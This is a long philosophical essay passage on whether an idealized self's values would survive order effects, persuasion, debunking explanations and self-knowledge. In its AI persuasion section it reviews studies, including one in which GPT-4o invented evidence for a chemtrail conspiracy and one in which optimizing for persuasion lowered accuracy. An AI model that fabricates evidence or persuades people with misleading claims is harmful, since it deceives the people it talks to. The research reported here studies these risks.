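Researchers can't experiment on an idealized self, and no published novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, but weaker influences have been tested on real people. Some studies changed the order in which philosophers read moral cases, and others gave people a few minutes with an AI system meant to change their minds.

### The order of moral cases

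One objection to extrapolating a person's values is that the process might be extremely path dependent, meaning that the same arguments could lead the person to almost any values depending on the order in which they hear them. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders. If many of these led to different values, whoever chose the order could largely choose the result.

The order of evidence should not affect what an idealized self believes about ordinary facts. If the street trader updates by conditionalization, she ends up with the probability of rain given both the forecast and the clouds, whichever she checks first. Nothing similar guarantees that she will end up with the same values whatever order she hears arguments in, because an argument that changes what she cares about may also change how she responds to the next one.

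Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, looked for order effects in professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Two of their cases involve a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one, somebody can switch it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also paired a drunk driver who kills someone with one who gets home safely, and snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one.

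All three groups showed order effects of similar size. People were more likely to judge the switch and the push alike if they had read about the push first, and their view of the switch changed more than their view of the push. Some of this could be learning, since someone who has just read about the push has more to consider when she comes to the switch. But the participants also judged general principles after they had all read the same cases. The order of the cases still influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Order did not affect the philosophers' view of a principle about acting and failing to act, however, and the other participants showed the opposite pattern.

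In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The participants rated two boxcar cases on a seven-point scale and then considered how to respond to disasters. One disaster was a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. People tend to choose the certain option when the options are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

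Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The pause did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and these effects were no smaller among philosophers than among other academics. They were also no smaller among people who already knew the problems, had held stable opinions about them, or claimed expertise on those specific issues. Philosophers had sometimes objected that earlier experiments tested only untrained people, a reply known as the expertise defence. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, presents Schwitzgebel and Cushman's work as a pioneering test of this defence.

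Even so, the experiments do not show that changing the order can lead a person to any values at all. A philosopher who judges flipping the switch slightly more harshly has not acquired new values. For the objection to succeed, small shifts would have to add up over many arguments instead of cancelling out, and neither experiment tested whether they do.

Defenders of extrapolation also reply that order effects are facts, so a fully informed self would know about them. Most people don't want values that depend on which argument they heard first, and an informed self would presumably keep reflecting until it found values that didn't. The 2015 results are evidence against this correction being quick or automatic, since even self-described experts failed to make it. They are weaker evidence about what long reflection could do, because fifteen seconds is very short and nobody showed the participants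 how they would have answered if they had seen the cases in the other order.

Knowing about an order effect also doesn't show a person which answer is right. Suppose a woman learns that she would rate flipping the switch at 4 if she read about it first and at 5 if she read about it after the push. She could settle on 4, on 5, or on the average, but the effect gives her no reason to prefer any of them. She can think further, but those thoughts will also come in some order. One order might lead her to a stable view and another to a different, equally stable view, and either way she would believe she had corrected the problem.

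### A few minutes with an AI system

The order experiments used short, neutral descriptions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on deliberate persuasion, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. AI systems argued for set positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's.

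The average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. When the researchers contacted participants from one experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Facts worked better than psychological techniques. An AI told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the position in terms of the listener's moral concerns did worse than the simple instruction, as did drawing the listener out in a sympathetic exchange of experiences, though both methods sound more likely to reach a person's values. Giving the AI personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

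In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. AI also had a larger effect on donations. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

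The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, which could be ordinary learning. People might also take the sheer number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a mistake an idealized self would not make. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument to which a particular listener is most receptive. This last possibility is the most worrying for an idealized self, which considers far more arguments than anyone in the experiments did.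 It might be especially receptive to an argument because the argument is good or because the argument exploits a weakness, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations about four and a half months after those conversations. If these systems' arguments could overpower people, most of the change should have lasted longer.

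### Does the truth persuade better?

Persuasion can move people towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something else with the AI. In the original analysis, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. A check two months after the first experiment found no sign that the effect had faded.

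Costello and colleagues later found errors in their published data and inconsistencies in how they had screened participants, and they released corrected data in September 2026. In their main analyses, which now cover 2,044 believers, the conversations still reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

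Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether this success depended on the AI being right. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions. After GPT-4o invented evidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, one participant's confidence in this theory rose from 49% to 99%.

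People also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them. In the 2026 experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

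Optimizing for persuasion can reduce accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time when it was instructed to supply information and 78% of the time under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a second model to select, from at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This selection is a very small version of the search for persuasive inputs that worries Wei Dai.

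The falsehoods themselves may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. They also found no evidence that false claims had an extra effect after accounting for the total number of claims. Accuracy may simply fall when a system produces as many claims as it can.

Truth had an advantage under some conditions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 11 points when arguing against them, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for them. In some conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it ended up disputing it. Across the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who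 heard the case for one. A second conversation, which rebutted the AI's false claims, brought average belief below where it had started. The confidence of the participant who had been 99% sure of the aircraft theory fell to 10%.

Some people became more confident in false theories even when their AI was required to be accurate. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as the recruiter did with the lonely student. An idealized self with full information would have that context, but one that received filtered information might not.

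The researchers could tell which conversations misled people because nearly all the conspiracy theories were false. They would have had no such check if the AI had argued that loyalty matters less than fairness.

### From opinions to values

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to testing values. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant discussed four cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

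Ratings moved in the intended direction and had not moved back two weeks later. Among the 26 people who provided data on becoming stricter, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Among the 47 who heard arguments for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The conversations had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

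These changes are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. The control cases had an average rating that was already near the middle, so their stability does not rule out this drift as an explanation. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses did rule it out, but an experiment that also pushed some ratings towards the extremes would be more convincing. They also infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

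Even if the effect is real, people's ratings may change without their values changing. A participant might have thought of an innocent reason for the manager's decision while caring as much as before about fair promotions. Someone whose rating moves from 7.5 to 6.8 also continues to think the act is clearly wrong.

There is some evidence that more central convictions are harder to change. In their original analysis of the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the conversations lowered belief by about 6 points among people who considered their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world, a detectable drop but much smaller than the average. Even such an important theory, though, is a belief about facts and not a value such as honesty or love for one's children.

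### How close is this to superpersuasion?

People who fear overpowering arguments partly fear superpersuasion, the ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything. The effects measured in the experiments are much weaker than that. In the first two 2026 studies with human persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. This is a large effect for a conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, but about half of the opponents still did not support the position.

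AI systems have improved quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found them about as persuasive as people on average. He also argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same systems. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise thinks AI systems probably do not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Unlike paid participants, who have agreed to read long messages from a stranger, voters can close the window and talk to a friend who disagrees.

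Larger models alone may not change this very much. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that using a hundred times as much computing power for a model's initial training would add only about 3.2 points. That estimate extends a trend among existing systems, so it could miss the effect of a new method of persuasion. Changes to later training mattered more, with a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training.

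An idealized self would lack some ordinary protections, such as boredom, a short attention span and the chance to leave. But unlike the participants, it could stop after each of the 37 claims, check it, and look for the best reply before going on. If AI systems persuade mainly by making claims faster than people can examine them, they should lose most of their advantage against such a listener. More time would not help against an argument that damaged the listener's judgement before it could reply. No experiment has found such an argument, but a few minutes of conversation about politics would be unlikely to reveal one.

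## Can learning where one's values come from destroy them?

A person's value can weaken when she learns why she holds it, even if no one argues against it. A debunking explanation explains why someone holds a belief or value without referring to its correctness. An idealized self with full information would have such an explanation for many of its values, and perhaps all.

A debunking explanation may give a person a reason to drop a value, or reveal that she was mistaken about the thing she valued. Suppose a woman treasures a violin because her uncle told her that her great-grandfather carried it out of Odessa in 1919. After the uncle dies, she finds his receipt for it from a shop in Leeds, dated 1974. An explanation may also weaken a person's motivation without giving any reason to drop the value. A new father reads that hormones produce much of the tenderness he feels for his daughter,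 and for some weeks he feels foolish whenever he picks her up. Unlike the woman, who learned something about her violin, he has learned nothing about whether his daughter matters, so the information has only destabilized him.

### An explanation of one value

Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause. She would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers.

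It isn't obvious what reason this gives Betty to reconsider her cause. Suppose the cause is cleaning up a river. Her discovery about herself doesn't change how dirty the river is. But she had taken the strength of her feelings as a sign that the river mattered more than, say, the local food bank. She now knows that she would have felt as strongly about whatever Beatrice had chosen, so her feelings are no longer good evidence that the river matters more. She has reason to compare the two again, and she might keep her cause on better grounds.

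It also matters whether Betty's passion still depends on her desire to impress Beatrice. If Beatrice moved away fifteen years ago and Betty still spends her Sunday mornings counting mayfly larvae, learning that this desire sparked her passion gives her little reason to give it up.

Betty can judge her motive because she has other values to judge it by, such as her view that wanting to look good is a poor basis for a life's work. That view has causes too, perhaps the influence of a stern grandmother, and so do any values she would use to judge that influence. If every causal explanation counted against a value, no value would survive, so an explanation can't count against a value merely because it is causal.

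### An explanation of nearly all of them

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts by explaining most human values through natural selection. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Across cultures, people tend to think that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Street thinks that natural selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that these tendencies influence what people judge on reflection. She doesn't claim that people inherit moral opinions themselves. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that they should kill offspring that were not their own, and females might not blame them for it.

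Street aims her argument at realism about value in general, not only morality. She asks how the evolutionary pressures relate to the truths that realists take to be independent of everyone's attitudes, and argues that neither possible answer works.

Suppose the realist says that there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat would reach Bermuda only by luck, and human values would probably be mostly wrong. The realist may reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflection always tests some evaluative judgements against others. If evolution has led nearly all of them astray, the judgements people use to test their values are unreliable too.

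The realist can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognize truths about value, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one is better. A parent who feels that a crying baby demands attention will tend to raise more surviving children, whether or not any independent truth makes that feeling correct. On this simpler account, evaluative judgements work somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, because both link a situation to a useful response. Street argues that this account doesn't need independent truths about value and better explains why people make these particular judgements.

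Realists often cite pain as something that is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies with another dilemma. If pain is by definition a sensation that the creature dislikes, then its badness depends partly on an attitude. If pain is not defined this way, the realist must say that a patient who enjoys the sensation because of a drug still has a reason to end it. A realist might accept that pain's badness depends on raw dislike but deny that it depends on what anyone believes or judges. That realism would be more modest than the one Street attacks, but it is perhaps all that many realists want.

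Street concludes that value depends on creatures who value things, not that nothing is valuable. On one such view she describes, people have a reason to do something if their judgement that they have one would survive testing against their other values and the facts. Evolution supplied many of the values they start with, so it is no coincidence that they think breaking their bones is bad and are right. They can still make mistakes. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that opinion would not survive the test.

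This view is close to the constitutive reading of extrapolated volition. On that reading, the idealized self can learn all of evolutionary biology, and Street's argument gives it no reason to give up its values. The argument is more troubling on the evidential reading, because it casts doubt on whether human values, however well informed, would lead anyone to an independent good.

Some people would lose more. Suppose a judge has turned down bribes all his life because he believes that justice is part of the structure of the universe, whether or not anyone cares about it. If Street is right, the judge, like the owner of the violin, was mistaken about the thing he valued. He may discover that he cares about the people in his courtroom anyway, or that he doesn't.

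### Losing a concept

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, even if nobody finds a belief to be false. He imagined a very traditional society whose members confidently use concepts such as treachery and gratitude, and rarely reflect on them. These concepts describe what somebody has done and also give people reasons to act. Because the members apply them to real features of the world and can correct one another's mistakes, Williams thought that they could have ethical knowledge. If they began to reflect and stopped using a concept, they would lose the knowledge that they had expressed with it.

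Suppose the people of a mountain valley consider it a grave insult to let a guest eat first, and have a word for doing so. Everyone knows that the miller's son insulted a guest this way at his sister's wedding. Then a schoolteacher explains that the custom began during a century of feuds, when a host ate first to show that he hadn't poisoned the food. The feuds ended long ago, and young people stop using the word. After a generation, nobody knows that the miller's son insulted anyone, though nobody ever discovered that he hadn't.

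One reply is that the villagers never had this knowledge. They assumed that the act deserved shame, and if it didn't, their belief was always false. Another is that they have kept the part worth keeping, since the schoolteacher can still report that the miller's son did what his grandparents had a word for. Both replies are persuasive about soup at a wedding, but they are harder to accept when the concept is gratitude or loyalty. Someone could tell a similar story about how those concepts once helped people who are now dead, but few of us would be glad to stop using them.

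Williams did not recommend avoiding reflection. He thought people might gain other knowledge in exchange, such as knowledge of history and human nature, and that they could not deliberately return to an unreflective life. An idealized self would have reflected on far more than any villager. If it no longer thought in terms of loyalty, it could still predict what an old soldier would consider loyal, but might see no reason to want him to do it.

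### When nothing seems to matter

When he was about fifty, Leo Tolstoy lost his sense that anything was worth doing. In *A Confession*, which he wrote around 1880, he describes himself as healthy, rich and famous, with a family he loved. But whenever he thought about acquiring more land or becoming more famous than Shakespeare, he asked himself what would come of it and had no answer. He hid a rope from himself and stopped hunting with a gun because he feared he would kill himself. When he looked to science for the meaning of his life, the only answer he found was that he was a chance collection of particles that would hold together for a while and then fall apart.

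Tolstoy had learned very little that was new, since he had always known that he would die. Dwelling on familiar facts seems to have drained his desires, much as vivid facts might extinguish desires in Brandt's therapy. A doctor today might suspect depression. Tolstoy recovered by turning to the faith of the peasants, and came to think that reason alone could not have told him why to live.

In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel argued that the usual reasons for such despair are bad ones. If nothing people do now will matter in a million years, then it also doesn't matter now what will be true in a million years. And not every reason needs another reason behind it, since a person with a headache needs no further justification for taking an aspirin. Nagel thought the sense of absurdity comes from a conflict within each person. People cannot help taking their lives seriously, but they can always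 step back and see whatever they are serious about as arbitrary or open to doubt. He recommended responding with irony, because if nothing matters, then that fact doesn't matter either.

Guy Kahane, in "If Nothing Matters" (2017), agrees that it couldn't be bad if nothing mattered, but he thinks that believing that nothing matters would have dramatic effects. Someone who really believed that nothing was good or bad would stop believing that particular things were, and much of what people want depends on such beliefs. Kahane therefore doubts the assumption, common among philosophers, that such people would carry on more or less as before. Many philosophers also assume that they should carry on, but Kahane points out that if nothing matters, it can't be true that they should do anything.

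People can hold this belief without letting it affect the rest of their lives. A student can defend it in a seminar and then run for the last train because his grandmother is expecting him. An idealized self would be too consistent to keep the belief separate in this way.

On the constitutive reading, a person's good depends on what her idealized self wants for her. Suppose that the idealized self learns that no value is independent of people's attitudes, concludes that nothing matters, and stops wanting anything for her. Nothing is then good for her, and the conclusion has become true because the idealized self drew it.

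A defender can answer that the conclusion didn't follow. On the constitutive reading, things never needed independent value to matter, so its absence is no reason to stop wanting them, and an idealized self doesn't make mistakes in reasoning. But this answer doesn't help if the idealized self loses its desires without inferring anything, as the new father lost his ease with his daughter.

### What happens when people doubt free will

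Psychologists have tried to weaken people's belief in free will, which many people think morality needs, though they have not turned anyone into a convinced nihilist in a laboratory. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) gave 30 students a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that either called free will an illusion or did not discuss it. The students then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with about 10 times in the other group.

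Students in this experiment cheated by doing nothing, so the passage may have made them more passive rather than less honest. In a second experiment, with 122 students, cheating required action. Some of them spent a minute on each of 15 statements, including one that described people as biological computers designed by evolution and programmed by the environment, a debunking explanation much like Street's. Students who read these statements and then marked their own tests, paying themselves a dollar for each correct answer, took more money on average than the other groups did. But they shredded their answer sheets, and the researchers knew only how much each group had taken, so one or two people in a group could have done all the cheating, as Vohs and Schooler acknowledge.

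Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce these results. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts, two of them from the same project, and counts all three as failures. In that project, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, Buttrick and colleagues tested 621 people. Half the test used materials close to the original. The other half used a clearer text and a better measure of belief, in case the original text and measure explained an earlier failure, but the changes made no difference.

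In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues report five further studies, three of which measured cheating. They describe their efforts as largely unsuccessful, and had trouble even with the first step, changing what people believed about free will.

The largest review is *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022), in which Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Messages against free will reduced belief in it by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. The drop in the first of the 2008 experiments was about four times as large. The effect also seemed to fade within a single session. It was 0.38 when researchers measured belief straight after the message and 0.21 when participants did another task first.

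The effects on behaviour were less certain. Across 23 experiments, people who had read such messages behaved about 0.33 standard deviations more antisocially. But the effects tended to be large in small experiments and absent in large ones, which often happens when researchers publish only their successes. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this pattern, the estimate fell to zero. They also found no reliable effect on cheating, conformity or punishment. A separate analysis of the significant results gave no clear evidence either way.

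These experiments are somewhat reassuring about debunking. People can read that their choices are the product of genes and neurons and apparently behave much as they did before. But the average participant came to doubt free will only slightly more, and most of them probably returned to their ordinary beliefs the same day, so the experiments don't show what would happen to people who were fully convinced. An idealized self would remember what it had read and apply it to everything else it thought.

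Some philosophers have doubted free will for much longer. Derk Pereboom, for example, denies that people have the kind of free will needed to truly deserve blame, but argues that morality and love can survive without it. He has had years to consider what follows from his view, so he may be a better guide to an idealized self than a student who has just read a chapter by Crick. But he is only one example, and people whose values collapsed might be less likely to write books about the experience.

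### Carrying a value over

Yudkowsky argues that whatever someone says people should care about, a human brain produced that statement, and there is a physical explanation of why the person made it. He says this "does not devalue" the thing in question, and that people who feel existentially empty on learning it have no good reason to.

He is right that the existence of a physical explanation can't discredit anything by itself, since every belief has one, including a mathematician's belief that 17 is prime. This is a good answer to the new father, but it doesn't answer Betty, whose trouble is the particular explanation she has found.

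Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* develops the defence further with an imagined case in which people value warmth for its own sake, as they value their friends' happiness. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a cosy feeling from imagining particles bumping into one another, so people might despair and say that heat doesn't exist, even though their baths are as hot as before. Arbital's rule is that when something turns out to consist of something else, people should by default feel about the second thing as they felt about the first. They might practise by imagining warmth whenever they think of fast particles. This would not be self-deception, because warmth consists of fast particles.

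Physics shows only that heat consists of moving particles. Someone disappointed by this has added the claim that heat is worth having only if it does not consist of anything else. People can reject that claim without disputing the physics. Arbital applies the same reasoning to happiness and neurons, to responsibility and the causes of action, and to rightness. The father could see the hormones as part of how he loves his daughter, not as a substitute for loving her.

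Artificial agents can face a version of this problem. de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal refers to temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its picture of the world. A designer could avoid this by defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, since the possible perceptions stay the same when its theory changes. But this would work poorly for most human values, because a man who wants his friends to be happy wants more than to keep seeing them smile.

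### Honest rescues and evasions

The heat example makes rescuing a value look easy because nothing is missing once heat turns out to be moving particles, which still melt ice and warm cold hands. Rescue is harder for a widow who has prayed every night for thirty years, believing she will see her husband again, and who then loses her faith.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Which values are stable under ontology* argues that changes in what people believe exists do not harm their values. On this view, a person who valued faith in God and then stopped believing may really have valued something that still exists, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, and can now pursue it directly. Otherwise, she valued having an accurate picture of the world and honestly believed that God was part of it.

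But the widow most wanted to see her husband again, and telling her that she had only ever wanted a sense of purpose would be an evasion. It would be more honest to say that her love and memories of him still matter, but that she will not see him again. Rescuing a value by giving it a new object is honest if the new object gives people what they cared about in the old one, and if the rescuer admits whatever is lost. Because an ingenious person can make almost anything look like a successor to the old value, it also helps to decide beforehand what would count as losing it.

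Responsibility is a mixed case. Suppose a woman learns that her brother's theft had causes that go back to before his birth. She can still want him to apologize, repay the money and become someone she can trust. But she may also have wanted him to suffer, because she thought he could have acted differently even if everything before the theft had been exactly the same. If every act has such causes, that thought is false. Using "free will" to mean his ability to respond to reasons would keep most of what she cared about, but it would not justify her wish that he suffer.

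Arbital suggests imagining that one had always known the truth and that nobody had ever said it was upsetting. That can help with needless panic, but it is too weak to be the only test. If the judge had grown up in a country where every verdict was for sale, he might have taken that for granted too.

Carrying a value over also works only for discoveries about what something consists of. Betty has instead learned why she cares about the river, and it would be absurd for her to transfer her devotion to impressing Beatrice. When a person has built an explicit theory on a factual mistake, Arbital suggests going back to the feelings she had before adopting the theory. Someone who thought goodness was whatever God commanded, and who stops believing in God, could despair or look for the nearest thing to a god. Arbital favors dropping the theory and using those earlier feelings of right and wrong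 to judge what to do in the world as it is.

Going back can also remove too much. Arbital notes that the Christian idea that God created souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. If that idea is false, an idealized self that discarded every conviction with a factual error in its history might discard the belief that all people have rights. It might recover that belief from sympathy and a dislike of cruelty, but people had both for thousands of years while they kept slaves. Arbital leaves open how much of a person's explicit morality to preserve.

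Consistency doesn't determine whether to rescue a value at all. Arbital compares someone who has erased every feeling about warmth with someone who feels about moving particles as people used to feel about warmth. Both are free of inner conflict, and neither wants to become like the other, so a confused person can't choose between them by asking which is more coherent. Arbital appeals to what already seems sensible to her while she is confused, and concedes that one could call this circular.

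It adds that humans are perhaps lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds. If a philosopher half persuades someone to stop caring about warmth, that person still has the old feelings and may change their mind on a cold morning. An idealized self with enough self-control to remove a feeling may lack this protection. If it removed one because of a bad argument, it might later find the flaw and still not want the feeling back.

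## Does seeing oneself accurately weaken motivation?

A person can keep all her values and still stop acting on them because she has learned something discouraging about herself. Suppose a woman about to put her savings into a restaurant believes she cooks better than anyone else in town. If she found out that her cooking was merely good, she might never sign the lease. Some psychologists think that most healthy people similarly need to overrate themselves and their prospects to stay motivated.

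Bortolotti and Antrobus discuss the more general hypothesis that accurate judgements about oneself are psychologically harmful and inaccurate ones beneficial in *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism*, though they note that recent studies give reason for caution. An idealized self with full information would have no flattering false beliefs about itself. If the hypothesis is right, such a self might know exactly how to get what the actual person values but no longer feel like trying.

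### The button and the green light

The best-known evidence comes from four experiments that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. They used a questionnaire to divide students into depressed and non-depressed groups. In each round, a student chose whether to press a button, and a green light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards, the student estimated how much control she had over the light.

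The correct answer is the difference between how often the light comes on when she presses and how often it comes on when she doesn't. If those rates are 75% and 25%, she has 50% control. If both are 75%, she has no control, even though the light usually comes on when she presses.

Alloy and Abramson were testing a theory that depressed people underestimate their influence on events, but the depressed students' estimates were surprisingly accurate in all four experiments. The other students made mistakes. When a light they couldn't affect came on often, or when they wanted it to come on, they thought they had some control over it. When they did have control but the outcome was unwelcome, they underestimated it. The idea that depressed people see some things more accurately became known as depressive realism.

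Later research has found a much weaker effect. In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants. On average, both depressed and non-depressed people judged things too favourably, by 0.14 and 0.29 standard deviations respectively, so depression seemed to reduce this bias without removing it. Depressed people's overall advantage in realism was only 0.07. It was smaller in studies that had an objective standard of accuracy (0.03) than in studies that had none (0.15).

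Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated one of the 1979 experiments with 246 online workers and 134 students. (This is Don Moore, a different psychologist.) Participants played 40 rounds. Some had no control over a light that came on a quarter or three quarters of the time, and others had partial control. Dev and colleagues found no evidence of depressive realism. Neuroscience News reports in *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* that online workers who were more depressed overestimated their control, the opposite of the original result, while depression made little difference among the students. Depression also made no difference to how much people overestimated their scores on an intelligence test.

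In an interview quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy said that Dev and colleagues' study was not a direct replication. They asked people about their control throughout the task instead of only at the end, and measured depression beforehand instead of on the day. They also repeated only the experiment with the least robust of the 1979 findings. Most importantly, their non-depressed participants did not show the usual illusion of control, and a test can't show that depressed people lack an illusion if nobody else has it either. Alloy added that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions and never meant that depressed people see the world more accurately in general.

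The illusion may be less common than psychologists once thought. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether letting people choose between equivalent options makes them feel more likely to succeed. It rarely did, and when it did, it was because some participants already believed the options were different.

Other results still support Alloy. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, volunteers with few depressive symptoms rated their control over an outcome they couldn't affect at 14.9 on average, while those with more symptoms rated it at 1.2. The difference only just reached statistical significance. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) combined 151 samples with 33,043 participants and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. Realism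 was more likely in judgements about control, oneself and complex problems, and distortion was more likely in severe depression and in judgements about ambiguous social situations. For example, people with severe symptoms were worse at working out other people's emotions from recordings, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*. An advisor with that weakness would be a poor guide to marriage or friendship, even if it judged its own control accurately.

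### Do passive people see more, or just press less?

Even where the effect is real, it may not show that accuracy weakens motivation. Suppose the light comes on in 30 of 40 rounds, chosen at random. A student who presses 36 times will see the light follow a press about 27 times, and will have only four rounds without a press for comparison. A student who presses 20 times will see the light about 15 times after a press and 15 times without one, which makes it much easier to notice that the button does nothing.

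*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) tested this explanation with a similar task. Among 49 students, those with more depressive symptoms pressed less often and gave lower, more accurate estimates of their control. Once the researchers accounted for how often students pressed, symptoms no longer predicted the estimates. In a second study, with 198 participants, the instructions influenced how often people pressed, and the link between mood and accuracy disappeared.

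On this explanation, the depressed students were more accurate because they were less active, which in this task happened to produce better evidence, and not because they had special insight into themselves. The hypothesis about motivation requires the opposite order, with people first seeing the truth and then giving up. A cheerful student could have become just as accurate by pressing the button only half the time.

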